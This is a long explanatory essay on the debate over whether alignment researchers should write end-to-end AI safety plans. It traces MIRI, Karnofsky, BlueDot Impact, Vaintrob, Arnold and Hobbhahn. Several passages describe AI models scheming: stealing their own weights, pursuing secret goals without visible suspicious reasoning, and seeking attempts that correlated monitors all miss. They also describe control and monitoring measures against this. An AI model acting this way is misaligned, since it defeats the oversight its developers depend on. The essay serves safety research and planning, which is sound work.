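# Whether writing end-to-end safety plans is a worthwhile use of alignment researchers' time

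## What an end-to-end safety plan is, and how the question arose

An end-to-end safety plan is a written account of who does what, when and why, from the present to a safe outcome with very capable AI. Such plans usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work. A few companies, known in the field as labs, are trying to build AGI, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Far fewer people work on alignment research than on building AGI. These researchers, some inside the labs and some outside, study how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend.

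In 2025 people working on AI safety argued about whether alignment researchers should spend their time writing such plans. Writing them takes time from what the field calls object-level research, meaning experiments and theory on AI systems themselves rather than work on strategy or priorities. Supporters thought a plan would show which problems nobody was working on. Sceptics expected plans to be out of date within months, or to reassure people who ought to stay worried.

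People use the word "plan" for several kinds of document, which easily muddles the argument. It helps to compare how each kind covers one problem, preventing the theft of a model's weights.

### One problem, five kinds of document

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model on their own machines and remove its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, at hundreds of millions of dollars. It lists no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

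The model could also steal its own weights, by copying them to a computer outside the lab, if it is scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Safeguards meant to work even if the AI system is scheming are called AI control. One such safeguard is to monitor the model's chain of thought, the visible text in which it works through a problem before answering. So even this narrow problem needs both security engineers and alignment researchers.

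A research agenda turns the problem into questions that researchers can take up as projects. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists adequate cybersecurity for model weights as an open problem, with further work needed on the routes an attacker might take. It also covers a less obvious kind of theft, in which the attacker reconstructs a model from its answers to queries. But an agenda sets no deadline, so a question can still be open in five years without anyone having failed.

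A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which safeguards apply once its models reach stated capability levels. California and New York already require one, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect model weights according to what the model can do. If a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, the recommended standard is precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control over software updates. If a model can automate the work of top research teams, the standard is something close to Security Level 4 on a scale from RAND, an American research institute, which means defence against states. Anthropic expects to meet the first standard, but it makes no promise to meet the second that would hold regardless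 of what its competitors do.

Frameworks are the documents people most often mistake for plans. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025) makes this mistake in its title, though its text acknowledges that the labs don't use the word "plan". It describes OpenAI's framework as "more of a spec plus tests". For example, the company commits to making a model robust against users who try to talk it out of its safeguards, but doesn't explain how.

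A scenario is a story of how events might go. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional American company called OpenBrain starts 2026 with the security of an ordinary 3,000-person technology firm. Chinese intelligence agencies prepare to steal its model weights, and the Communist Party's leaders wonder whether to take the current model or wait for a better one, since they may get only one chance. In 2027 China steals the weights and stays nearly level with the United States, according to the summary in *Introducing AI 2027*. The story shows vividly why the timing of security work matters, but it deliberately gives no one in the real world a task. *AI 2027* aimed at predictive accuracy and warned readers not to take it as a recommendation. The same group made recommendations in a separate document in 2026, which *Introducing Plan A* says "isn't another prediction".

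A playbook lists interventions that are each useful on their own, without joining them into one sequence. Security is on the list because any added protection helps, regardless of how the other interventions turn out.

An end-to-end plan has to schedule the protection of model weights alongside its other steps. The writer names a lab and the people responsible, sets a date by which the defences must be in place, and ties that date to a particular model, which the lab will not train until the defences are ready. Security gives the lab time, so the plan also has to cover how the lab will use that time and what happens if the defences are late.

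Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of goals with target dates, goes part of the way toward an end-to-end plan. One goal is a broad hardening of the company's internal systems against attacks on its model weights, due by July 1, 2027. The company also calls it plausible that its AI could automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but it doesn't name the hardening among them. On Anthropic's own dates, then, a more dangerous model could arrive some months before the hardening is finished. How much this matters is debatable, since early 2027 is the near end of a range and partial hardening would give some protection. But the gap is visible only because the roadmap includes both dates, and making such problems visible is more or less the case for writing plans.

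### The challenge of 2022 and the playbook of 2023

That case is older than the disputes of 2025. In 2022 OpenAI published a post on its approach to alignment research, which proposed using AI systems to help align later ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit and one of the oldest organisations concerned with AI risk, thought the approach was wrong. But two of its leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, praised OpenAI for having a plan and publishing it. They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same, in a post that their colleague Rob Bensinger wrote up.

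MIRI argued that writing a plan makes a project state its crucial assumptions in one place. Contradictions between them are then easier to spot, and when new information overturns one, the project can work out which later steps depended on it. These benefits do not require events to follow the plan, which MIRI thought nobody should expect. A lab could include branches where it was unsure and leave the sensitive parts vague. MIRI also hoped that labs would start competing to have the most reasonable plan.

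Stating a plan's assumptions clearly is a decent answer to the complaint that plans become outdated, because people can at least see which assumption failed if they go back and check. One reader who took up MIRI's invitation to criticise OpenAI's post wanted the company to publish predictions that would test its assumptions, and to set up a system for changing course if they turned out false. The reader also complained that OpenAI had only produced a "meta-plan".

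MIRI's claims about what the labs actually had were less well supported. Yudkowsky had the impression that neither Anthropic nor DeepMind had a plan, even a secret one, but MIRI had not shown either lab a draft. One commenter replied to Bensinger that it would be very surprising if the labs had done very little strategic thinking, and less surprising if they lacked an agreed, written version of it. Soares had guessed much the same. The lack of a written version would still be a problem for MIRI's purposes, since nobody can check different people's assumptions against each other until they are written down. A few months later, DeepMind's alignment team published slides about its approach, warning that the company had not endorsed them and that they were not a complete plan.

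When a reader asked, Bensinger admitted that MIRI had no plan for solving alignment either. But he said a plan was crucial for organisations trying to build AGI, which MIRI was not trying to do. The argument over who should write such plans began around then.

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, said that people kept asking him for the plan to avoid a catastrophe from misaligned AI, but that he preferred to offer a playbook. He reasoned that you need a plan when failure is the default and success requires several unlikely things to happen, as when someone starts a company. He thought AI risk was different because there was a real chance of avoiding disaster even if the field grew no further and made no surprising discoveries, and he wanted to improve those odds wherever he could.

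He listed four interventions: alignment research, standards and monitoring for AI development, a successful but careful AI lab, and information security. (He disclosed that his wife was president of Anthropic, an AI lab, which is relevant to the third.) He thought that more success with any one of them would help more, even if the world neglected the other three, and that people could mostly choose among them by personal fit. He concluded that this was about as much of a plan as anyone needed for the time being.

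Karnofsky's disagreement with MIRI is about how separate successes combine. Suppose that a good outcome needs four independent things to go right, that three of them each have a 90 percent chance, and that the fourth, which nobody is working on, has a 10 percent chance. The chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 7 percent. Perfecting the first three raises it only to 10 percent, while getting the neglected one to 50 percent raises it to about 36 percent. In that case, finding the neglected requirement is very valuable, and writing a plan is a way to look for it. In Karnofsky's view, each success helps by itself, so people can do more of whatever is working and leave the gaps alone. He acknowledged that many people thought the odds were too poor for a playbook, and said he did not understand why they were so confident.

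Security fits his scheme least well, as he partly conceded. For each of the other three interventions, he could describe a success big enough to put the world in a very good position without help from the rest, but for security he had only one far-fetched case. Better security usually delays a thief by months, which lets a careful lab keep its lead. That lead is worth having only if the lab uses it for something, such as alignment research. Two items on the list then have to happen in the right order, which starts to turn the playbook into a plan.

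### What researchers thought in 2023 and 2024

The best record of wider opinion from this period is *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), which reports 17 interviews with AI safety experts held between March 2023 and February 2024. One question had the experts imagine that the AI safety community's work had prevented a catastrophe, and then explain what the community had done. Their answers varied enough that it would have been hard to write a single plan they all agreed with. Eight talked about technical solutions, seven about regulation, six about spreading a safety mindset among AI developers and four about basic scientific understanding, with some giving more than one answer.

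A handful objected to the whole project because they thought people in AI safety already spent too much time on theories of impact, meaning accounts of how a piece of work would reduce the risk. The researcher Richard Ngo gave the fullest version of a related doubt. When McLean asked how better science would lead to safety, Ngo said that he could make up answers but mostly tried not to, because understanding helps in ways nobody can predict. He said that "the entire history of science is just plans constantly failing" while people make discoveries by accident. Ajeya Cotra was more sympathetic to planning. In the good outcome she described, a lab's tests show that its models are becoming dangerous, and the lab has already written down what it will do at that point.

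These interviews are now dated, and they were not a representative poll. McLean chose people partly for their diversity of opinion and partly because they were easy to reach. He reported only views that came up, so more interviewees may have shared the objections than the handful who raised them. Nobody from MIRI, the organisation that had pressed hardest for plans, was available. The interviews do show that, before 2025, people inside the field who took the risk seriously already had doubts about planning.

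### Short timelines

By 2025 more people held short timelines, the view that AGI may arrive within a few years. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats powerful AI by 2030 as plausible and therefore aims for an approach that the company could put into use at any time. Estimates have stayed short since. In the 2026 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028.

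Short timelines strengthen both sides of the argument. If only a few years of research remain, each week a good researcher spends on a strategy document is a larger share of the time left. But postponing the planning, once a respectable option, also leaves less time to do it. Some safety work has to wait in any case, such as checking each line of the final system's code for bugs, which can't be done before the code exists. *“Endgame safety” for AGI* gives this as an example of what it calls endgame safety, meaning whatever people leave until the last moments before powerful AI, or even after it appears.

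Other work cannot wait. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, securing hardware supply chains and facilities against theft of model weights would probably take years, so a lab that expects AGI in three years and puts off the decision for two would probably not finish in time. Somebody has to work out which jobs can wait, which is already a kind of planning. In January 2025, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation group Apollo Research, explicitly based a call for plans on short timelines.

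The debate since then has mostly been about five claims. The first is that writing a plan exposes gaps, because a writer who has to connect each step to the next will notice steps that nobody is working on. A stronger claim is that plans set priorities, which is true only if someone changes what they work on as a result. Critics answer that plans become outdated, which does the most harm when people keep following one after its assumptions have failed. They also say that plans give false confidence, because a neat document can make an unsolved problem look as if someone is handling it. Finally, they say that writing plans displaces research. How much this matters depends on how many hours the writing takes and what the writers would otherwise have done.

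## Adam Jones's search for plans and Dmitry Vaintrob's objection

BlueDot Impact runs courses that prepare people for work in AI safety, and around the end of 2024 it realized it didn't know what to teach. In an advertisement for a strategist, it said it wasn't certain what people needed to work on for AI to go well. It had looked for someone else's plan to build its courses around but hadn't found a suitable one.

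*AI safety strategist work test public details*, BlueDot Impact's background notes for applicants, gives examples of questions the organisation couldn't answer. One was whether mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, would help make AI safe. Another was how much the global south mattered for reducing catastrophic risk. BlueDot said it would fix this by writing a concrete plan itself, partly for its courses and partly to give the rest of the field a direction.

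Adam Jones, who ran the courses, spent several weeks looking for plans that covered the whole problem, including what comes after intent alignment, which he defines as getting an AI system to try to do what its creators intend. He reported on the search in January 2025 in *AI safety content you could create*, a list of articles he wished somebody would write. Intent alignment leaves much unsolved. Jones had argued in an earlier article that a race between labs may push even careful ones to release unsafe systems, and that whoever gets advanced AI first may gain permanent military, economic or political dominance.

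Jones found no clear and well-publicised plan for all this, or even a very plausible story. Many of the documents stopped at alignment or became vague there. Others named an outcome, such as a pause in AI development, without explaining how anyone would bring it about. People had criticised some of these plans, but hardly anyone had tried to improve them, and he asked his readers to do that.

### What would have counted as a plan

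BlueDot had four criteria. A plan had to be sufficient, meaning that the world would be in a good state if people carried out every action in it. It had to be feasible, which generally ruled out plans that needed someone to act significantly against their own interests. It had to consist of actions people could take, since BlueDot couldn't learn from a story about future events what to train people for. And it had to cover everything necessary, not just the next few years or one country.

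BlueDot Impact later published these as a checklist and added some desirable but not essential qualities. A good plan can survive parts of it failing, and lets people find out early whether it is working. It is also specific enough to exclude some of the people who currently work in AI safety, because a plan with room for everyone's existing project has no priorities.

Jones's finding reflects how demanding the criteria are as well as the state of the field. Sufficiency and feasibility are very hard to achieve together. A worldwide halt to the most dangerous development might well be sufficient, but it would require some companies and governments to give up something they badly want. A plan in which a careful lab stays ahead of its rivals suits that lab's interests much better, but it requires everyone else to trust the lab with what it has built. Perhaps no document could have met the criteria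 in January 2025, however skilled its writer.

### What 100 hours produced

Jones spent over 100 hours on the question that January. He read more than 50 documents that could loosely be called plans and interviewed more than ten AI safety researchers.

BlueDot also tried to build its own plan, starting from the risks. For each risk, it would imagine several ways the risk could come about, break each into steps and look for a way to block each step. In a bioterrorism scenario, someone with violent aims gets access to a capable model, gets instructions from it, buys materials, makes a pathogen and releases it. A lab could train the model to refuse at the second step, and suppliers could flag suspicious purchases at the third. BlueDot would then pick the smallest set of interventions that covered all the major risks.

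In its notes from December 2024, BlueDot Impact scored six possible methods, partly on how likely it was to avoid getting stuck using them. None scored above medium on that criterion. Starting from risks scored low, but BlueDot tried it first because it looked easy to begin.

The planning did become a tar pit. BlueDot Impact later explained that about five risks had turned into about 25 scenarios, 125 steps and potentially thousands of interventions. Language models could do a rough first pass, but combining the results was extremely difficult because many interventions conflict. For example, restricting open-weight models makes misuse harder but also keeps AI in fewer hands. The method favoured small fixes over changes that would deal with many problems together. It also worked badly for gradual loss of control, where things go somewhat wrong in many places at once and there is no single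 chain of steps to break.

BlueDot made more progress with milestones. It imagined that people would learn to control very capable AI, then agree to deploy only AI they could control, then stop its owners from dominating everyone else. Next would come an economic transition in which most people kept some power, and finally a world of abundance. But the milestones had no fixed order, since a struggle over power could easily break out while labs were still negotiating over deployment. The most useful result was a set of actions that would help at several milestones, such as buying time and building political capital, which is closer to a playbook than a plan.

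The main thing Jones published was a list of routes to success, which BlueDot Impact last updated in June 2025. Countries could pool their efforts in a joint laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre, and develop advanced AI there first. They could also agree not to build the most dangerous systems and set up inspections, as they have for nuclear material, or deter each other with threats of sabotage. Within one country, a responsible lab or government project could try to win the race and use its lead well, or society could strengthen its defences and institutions so that it survives whatever AI is developed. Jones called another route muddling through, and included Karnofsky's playbook in it. The last route was some combination of these, which he said people often forgot was an option.

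The list is useful to someone new to the field, but it isn't what BlueDot set out to write. It includes Jones's own rough plan, which is to align AI of about human level and then use that AI to align far more capable systems. This plan is insufficient by BlueDot's own checklist, because solving alignment is not enough. The notes on method and the checklist both end with the suggestion that it might be up to readers to build a plan that works.

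Jones, who was well informed, spent over 100 hours on the problem and came away with a map of the options, a checklist and some advice. Sceptics of planning can fairly count this as evidence for their view. But within weeks, his search also showed how little anyone had written about the period after alignment.

### Vaintrob's case for filling in the map first

Dmitry Vaintrob, a former mathematician who writes about AI safety, thought that Jones had been looking for the wrong thing. His January 2025 reply takes its opening words, *Alignment is not all you need*, from the title of Jones's earlier article, and begins with a fairy tale. A farmer's wife is miserable because, if she ever has a son, the axe hanging in the cottage might fall on his head. Vaintrob liked the AI safety community's readiness to just take the axe down, but he was bothered by a perfectionism he kept meeting there, in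 which people felt that they were lost unless they foresaw every danger.

Vaintrob's argument against end-to-end plans starts from the premise that people have very little idea what AGI will look like, how it will be misaligned, or which parts of checking it will be hard, even with impressive AI systems in daily use. In his view, researchers can't yet tell which of the behaviours that worry them now will turn out to matter and which will look silly in retrospect.

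Anyone who writes a complete plan in that position has to base it on the parts of the subject that people already understand. Vaintrob called this a streetlight effect, after the story of the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there, although he lost them in the park. The plan will be full of the techniques and dangers that people happened to be discussing at the time, and readers won't be able to tell from it how much is missing.

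A plan like that also ages quickly. The alignment community was growing and taking in new ideas at a rate that Vaintrob measured in months rather than years. If researchers have organised their work around an end-to-end plan, they are committed to an old picture of the problem just as a better one becomes available. (Whether the plans of that period did go stale is a matter of record by now, and a later section goes through it.)

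Vaintrob concluded that most alignment researchers should try to understand more before choosing a plan. For example, he didn't want someone studying how to quantify creativity in image-generating models to begin by writing down how the work would lead to saving the world. He argued that research can be worth doing on average before anyone can fully explain how it will help, and pointed out that researchers understood a lot more about AI than they had a few years before. Richard Ngo had told McLean much the same when declining to make up a path from better science to safety.

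Vaintrob supported some kinds of planning. He wanted people to collect a variety of rough pictures of how the future of AI might go. He also saw value in planning for areas where today's understanding would probably hold up at least partly, such as how AI will interact with governments and industry, and how the technology will scale. He thought some research, too, was too abstract or too speculative to be worth the time.

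These exceptions cover a good part of what Jones was asking for. Jones's main complaint was that plans became vague after alignment, when the questions are about who controls AI, how labs and countries coordinate, and what happens to people's livelihoods. Vaintrob's argument is strongest for the technical middle of a plan, where someone has to say which method will detect a scheming model that nobody has built yet. It is much weaker for the political parts, because companies competed and governments were slow long before AI, and a plan that assumes this will continue is unlikely to go out of date soon.

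John Wentworth opens *The Field of AI Alignment* with the same story of the drunk looking for his keys under a streetlight, but applies it to alignment researchers rather than planners. The worry is that people left to do good research will choose whatever gives quick, clear results, which may have little to do with the problem that kills them. Vaintrob's advice to fill in the map doesn't settle which gap to work on first, and choosing one requires at least a rough idea of where the research is meant to lead.

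*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* (2026) gives him a different answer. It accepts that a plan made of consecutive steps is fragile, because each step relies on some condition and the whole plan fails if any of them is false. It recommends actions that back each other up, so that the second still works if the first one's assumption is wrong, and the third still works if the first two assumptions are both wrong. If three independent conditions each have an even chance of being true, a plan that needs all three succeeds one time in eight, while a plan that needs at least one succeeds seven times in eight.

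This works well for assumptions the writer knows about and doubts. It helps less with Vaintrob's blank patches, because nobody can add a branch for a failure they haven't thought of. A broad plan will probably survive more surprises than a narrow one, but its writer is still limited by what they can currently see.

### Arnold's rule for how far ahead to plan

Raymond Arnold, who writes as Raemon and runs workshops on planning, replied to Vaintrob. He agreed that the real plans would not be end-to-end and that real solutions tend to be messier than idealists' beautiful schemes. But he thought planning was essential, even if the resulting plans were worthless. He wanted researchers to have a clear story of how their work fits into something that solves the hard parts of the problem, which he said most of them lacked.

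Arnold reasons backward from the key problems that somebody must eventually solve, because a researcher who only works forward can spend years on experiments that go well and don't matter. He also works forward through achievable goals that give him reasonable feedback on whether he is right, since a researcher who only works backward may never touch anything that could prove the idea wrong. He adds two rules of thumb, which are to show work to outsiders fairly regularly and to check that his work as a whole seems healthy. The second is meant to catch a plan that he has optimised to a brittle extreme.

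How much detail to write about a step depends on how far away it is. Arnold measures that distance in OODA (observe, orient, decide, act) loops, an idea Vaintrob traced to pilot training. In each loop, a person looks at what is happening, works out what it means, chooses what to do and does it, then starts again by observing the result.

Arnold plans fully to the end of the current loop. He also plans the second loop if he has a strong guess about how the first will go. He plans the rest of the research agenda as concretely as he can, assuming the first loop brings no major surprise. Beyond the agenda, he only pictures, as concretely as possible, what would have to happen for the work to do the world some good.

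In a hypothetical project, a researcher wants to know whether a monitor that reads a model's visible reasoning would detect scheming. She can reason backward from the fact that labs want to hand alignment research to AI systems they can't fully trust. To do that safely, a lab has to know when the system is working against it. She can also reason forward by taking a model available today, giving it a secret side goal, and counting how often the monitor catches it.

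Her first loop lasts three weeks, and she plans it almost day by day. She will observe by reading 200 transcripts, including every one where the monitor missed something. To orient, she will sort the misses by what seems to have gone wrong. By the end of the second week she will decide which explanation to test, and in the third she will act by running the test and showing colleagues the result. She also writes down in advance what result would make her give up on the monitor.

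She guesses that the monitor misses things when the reasoning is too short. If so, the second loop will test whether getting the model to write more helps, which she describes in a paragraph. The rest of the agenda fills half a page. Over a year she would repeat the test on other models, then on models trained to hide their goals, and publish the error rates. The last few lines describe how a lab's safety team would then use the error rates to decide how much unsupervised work a model may do, and give someone at the lab the authority to cut that work back.

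Suppose she then finds that in half of the misses the model pursued its secret goal without writing anything suspicious. Longer reasoning may not help, and no monitor that reads only the text can catch those cases. After three weeks, her second loop and most of the year's agenda are obsolete, but she has lost perhaps an afternoon of writing. The lines about the lab are still true because they describe what the lab needs, not how she planned to provide it. She can use them to look for other ways to reveal a model working against its owners, such as a monitor that watches its actions.

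In this example, the detailed middle of the plan becomes outdated while the sketchy far end still holds, which is roughly consistent with Vaintrob's argument. Sketching the far end also raised the question of whether anyone at the lab has the authority she is assuming, which no experiment on transcripts would have raised. Arnold wants researchers to expect such changes of direction and build them into the plan, though he expects them to be surprised anyway.

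An individual can easily follow his rule, but it doesn't provide a way to coordinate a field. If a thousand researchers each wrote a sensible plan of this kind, all of them might assume that someone else was dealing with the lab's chain of command. Jones had been looking for a document that would reveal such a gap.

### Planning a puzzle game without touching it

Part of Vaintrob's irritation came from an older discussion about an exercise that Arnold had devised with the puzzle game Baba Is You. In the game, the rules of a level are sentences made of word blocks, which players can push around to change the rules. Almost everyone learns by trying things, but Arnold had participants study the level without experimenting, write a complete plan for solving it and aim to be right first time.

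They wrote out the steps and gave a probability that each would go as expected. If they didn't recognise a part of the level, they made two or three guesses about how it might behave, and they could include a few alternative branches. Anyone who got stuck was to spend ten minutes listing possible ways to think about the problem. In the version Arnold later published, people who have failed three times can play normally.

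Three fairly young alignment researchers did the exercise with Arnold one at a time. Two were new to the game and got through the easy first levels without much difficulty. On a harder level, all three behaved in nearly the same way. Each decided the level looked impossible unless some questionable assumption was true, gave the assumption about a 70 percent chance, tried the plan and failed. Each then found a second questionable assumption, and a third, and still gave them about a 70 percent chance, though one researcher went down to 60 percent.

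All nine predictions were wrong. If the probabilities had been accurate and the attempts independent, the chance of that would have been about 1 in 40,000. The attempts weren't independent, since each person was stuck on a single level and may have misunderstood the same thing three times, but this does little to justify the estimates.

A later group included more experienced people, several of them pessimists about AI, and did better. One solved the level on the first attempt. Another failed but had given the plan suitably low odds. A third made three attempts, giving each about a 50 percent chance of success. This person expected surprises but was still taken aback by where they came from, and ended up unsure whether to believe in long-term planning at all.

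Other people have since tried the published version, some with a lot of success. One, who had played the game years earlier, solved two levels with the first plan he carried out, after rejecting many others on paper. He thought the probabilities had helped, because seeing a plan at 10 percent pushed him to look for a different one. He was also surprised to have several insights without touching the game.

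Arnold's lesson was that people who can see only one way to succeed start to deceive themselves into believing whatever that way requires. He thought this should scare alignment researchers, particularly theorists, who may get no feedback for years. He thought experimenters were at risk too, because the quick feedback they get from present-day models might not apply to far more capable ones. He had more hope for researchers who list their basic assumptions and have thought about what they would do if those were false.

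Vaintrob thought the obvious lesson was to avoid such situations. If intelligent people can't solve a small puzzle in one attempt, the field should try to ensure that nobody has to solve alignment in one attempt. He would write off scenarios in which researchers gain no new insight before someone builds AGI, since he considered success there basically impossible without superhuman help. He had seen people conclude from the exercise that researchers should practise solving problems in one attempt, which he thought was the wrong response.

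The participants had one good excuse for their optimism, because a puzzle has a solution. If you know a level can be solved, and you are sure it can't be solved unless some assumption is true, you should believe the assumption. The three researchers were wrong to think they had ruled out every alternative. There is no guarantee that alignment can be solved with the time and people available, so a researcher who reasons this way about AI has less excuse.

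The puzzle was also easier than research in the respect that matters most to Vaintrob, because its underlying rules, however odd, stay fixed and the whole level is on the screen. The participants still failed. A plan for AGI has to cross areas that nobody can see yet, and it would be strange if people were better at that.

In another respect the puzzle was unfairly hard, because its designer deliberately planted false leads. Nature doesn't do this, so in most sciences a first guess is more likely to be right. Whether the same is true in alignment depends on the AI. If a model is scheming, it would look for flaws in its safeguards, and the designer's false leads are a reasonable stand-in for that.

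The results support the fairly narrow conclusion that people trust their first plan too much when they can't think of a second. That is a good reason to write down assumptions and probabilities rather than give up on plans. The exercise can't show whether planning works better than exploring, because participants can't explore until the end. Several participants at a later meetup complained that nobody would do research that way, and one suggested adding a few small experiments between rounds of planning, which is close to what Arnold recommends for real projects.

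### Where the two agreed

By the end of the exchange, Vaintrob thought that he and Arnold largely agreed. He said that he liked Arnold's points about plans, and that Arnold's original account of the exercise wasn't the main example of what he objected to. He accepted that all planning and part of science require some prediction of things you can't test yet. But he thought researchers can often avoid working out a long sequence of steps by noticing regularities and developing intuitions.

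Vaintrob compared it to chess, which he had played competitively at school. Beginners stress the rule that you must plan in your head without touching the pieces. Strong players in a friendly game constantly move the pieces to show each other what might happen, because for them there is little difference between the board and their heads. He thought that keeping track of many moves is largely a novice's skill, and that science advances through better ideas about the position.

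Arnold and Vaintrob still differed in emphasis. Arnold thought that far too few researchers could explain how their work would help with the hard problem, while Vaintrob was more worried about researchers who felt they couldn't start without a grand plan. Both may be right about different people. They seem to agree that in practice a researcher should have a rough idea of the goal, plan the next experiment carefully and expect to change course.

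Jones came to a similar view. He advises people writing plans to set a strict time limit, show others rough outlines early and expect the first attempt to be wrong in important ways, which is fine if it is concrete enough for others to see how. By June 2025 he thought the most promising path probably involved different groups pursuing different strategies with loose coordination. But he hadn't given up on plans for the whole field, which Arnold and Vaintrob had mostly stopped discussing once they turned to how an individual should work. When Marius Hobbhahn published his call for plans, Jones summarised it for other readers and offered BlueDot's help.

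## Marius Hobbhahn's short-timeline plan and what writing it exposed

On January 2, 2025, Marius Hobbhahn published *What's the short timeline plan?*, which he said he had intended as a low-effort post. He imagined a lab that fully believes it will build AGI by 2027 and offers to carry out whatever plan he gives it, so long as the plan delays the lab by no more than three months. Hobbhahn wanted to have the best possible answer ready, but he didn't think that he or anyone else had one. Karnofsky and others had published lists of sensible measures. Hobbhahn found these insufficient for the stakes, though he allowed that their writers had probably never meant them as full plans. He wrote out his own best guess, mostly to get other people to improve on it.

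Hobbhahn's post is a better test than Jones's search of whether writing a plan exposes gaps and sets priorities. Jones looked for other people's plans and reported what was missing from them, while Hobbhahn wrote his own plan, listed its faults, and had readers criticize it in a long comment thread.

Hobbhahn's median forecast was that an AI system would be able to replace a top researcher at a lab in 2027, and that a year later the labs would have between ten thousand and a million automated researchers. He could see why others expected this to take longer, but he thought they should still give his dates at least roughly a 10 percent chance, and that this was reason enough to have a plan.

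The lab in his question also roughly resembled a real one. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the forecast, and its author knew of no other AI company with an official date.

### What the lab would have to do

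Hobbhahn thought the default outcome would be catastrophic unless two things went right. By the time AI can replace a top researcher, the lab must have secured its model weights and research secrets to at least Security Level 4 on the RAND scale. And the first AI system that greatly speeds up alignment research, say tenfold, must not be scheming successfully, either because it isn't scheming, because the lab detects the scheming, or because safeguards stop the scheming from working. If the lab meets both goals, it can use the system to do the equivalent of 100 years of safety research in less than a year, and use the results to make the next system safe.

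He was deliberately pessimistic about how much help would arrive before then. He assumed there would be no major alignment breakthroughs, only better versions of existing tools. He also assumed there would be no big treaties or laws, no change in the basic design of AI systems, and no willingness to stop racing. He hoped for some luck elsewhere, such as trustworthy lab leaders and no war on the way to AGI, but set those questions aside.

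Hobbhahn divided the measures into two layers. He wrote that any plan without the first would very likely end in catastrophe, and that the second would reduce the risk substantially but mattered less. He compared the whole plan to asking whether a car could at least have brakes before considering seatbelts or airbags.

Much of the first layer depends on whether people can still read a model's reasoning and whether that reasoning is faithful, meaning that it gives the real reasons for the model's actions. Hobbhahn thought the field had been very lucky that so much of a model's reasoning appears in plain language. He wanted labs to keep it that way even if this doubled running costs in ordinary use, or raised them fivefold where the stakes are high. The lab relies mainly on closely monitoring the model's reasoning and actions while the reasoning stays readable, with AI control as the backup.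 If the reasoning becomes unreadable, the lab relies mainly on control methods that don't require reading it.

The first layer also includes security, tests of whether the monitoring and control measures work, and research on how scheming develops. For example, Hobbhahn suggested searching 100 million real model responses for signs of scheming. His second layer contains improvements to existing alignment training, more basic research, openness about the lab's reasoning, and a culture that puts safety first.

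Hobbhahn's plan has more structure than Karnofsky's playbook, because the lab has a deadline and its main defence depends on what happens to visible reasoning. But it still falls short of an end-to-end plan, since it mostly stops when the first AIs start working as researchers and doesn't assign tasks and dates to particular people.

### The faults Hobbhahn found himself

Hobbhahn noticed that parts of his plan were inconsistent, because a lab that refuses to pause for more than three months might also refuse to pay more for readable reasoning.

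Rough arithmetic shows how bad the conflict could be. Suppose AI systems do all of a lab's research on a fixed supply of chips. If readable reasoning doubles the compute each task needs, the lab does six months' worth of research in a year and ends the year six months behind, which is twice the delay it said it would accept. If each task needs five times the compute, the lab ends the year more than nine months behind. The real loss would be smaller, since people would still do some of the work and the lab might not need readable reasoning for all of it. The delay would also matter less if every lab accepted the same slowdown, as Hobbhahn wanted, but nobody in his scenario can make them.

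He also didn't give figures for how much risk he expected or for the lab's risk budget, meaning how much risk it should accept. He suggested that someone set both figures, work out which actions the lab could take within that budget, and estimate how much safer those actions would make it than doing nothing. He thought even rough guesses would be informative.

Another weakness was that he had stacked defences without evidence that they fail independently. Suppose a lab has three monitors, each of which misses 10 percent of a model's attempts to deceive it. If the misses are independent, one attempt in a thousand gets past all three. If the monitors all miss the same attempts, one in ten does, and the second and third monitors add nothing. A scheming model would also look for attempts that all three miss. Hobbhahn wanted experiments on this, such as testing whether monitors of a model's output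 miss the same cases as simple probes of its internal activity.

Hobbhahn also had to set priorities because of the deadline. He liked basic research in areas such as interpretability, but gave it lower priority because he thought that working out the fundamentals first was too risky with two or three years left. He wanted labs to have the kind of safety culture that he thought existed only in militaries, if anywhere, but concluded that they probably couldn't build one in time. If he had to pick one part of it, he wanted a lab's leaders to agree on what evidence would make them pause, and then look for that evidence.

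Hobbhahn concluded that if a lab can't count on its culture, it may have to restrict what most of its employees can do, even if this makes them unhappy. A list of good interventions wouldn't have led him to this conclusion, because an item like "improve the safety culture" can stay on a list without a deadline.

In the comments, Hobbhahn said he had found writing the post "a good exercise for prioritization". This is direct evidence that planning sets priorities, at least for the planner, but it is one short remark by the person who did the work. Some of the ranking may also have been in his head already. His work at Apollo Research is on evaluations and scheming, and both are in his top layer. (He may have chosen that work because he thought it mattered most, of course.)

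### What readers found

Readers found several problems that weren't on his list. Asher Brass raised one of the most serious, which was about security. He pointed out that if labs only reach Level 4, Hobbhahn's minimum standard, the most capable states will succeed in stealing the weights once they make it a top priority. Hobbhahn's scenario relies to some extent on American projects keeping their lead and using it responsibly, and technology like that would be an obvious top priority for a rival. He had also written that labs probably couldn't implement everything recommended for Level 5, the top of the scale, within two or three years.

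Brass thought a plan should either explain how labs could reach Level 5 anyway, perhaps with heavy government investment, or still work if somebody steals the weights. Even Level 4 may have been a long way off. Another reader inferred from Google's published framework that the company's security was then below Level 3, though a former Google employee in the thread had a much higher opinion of it.

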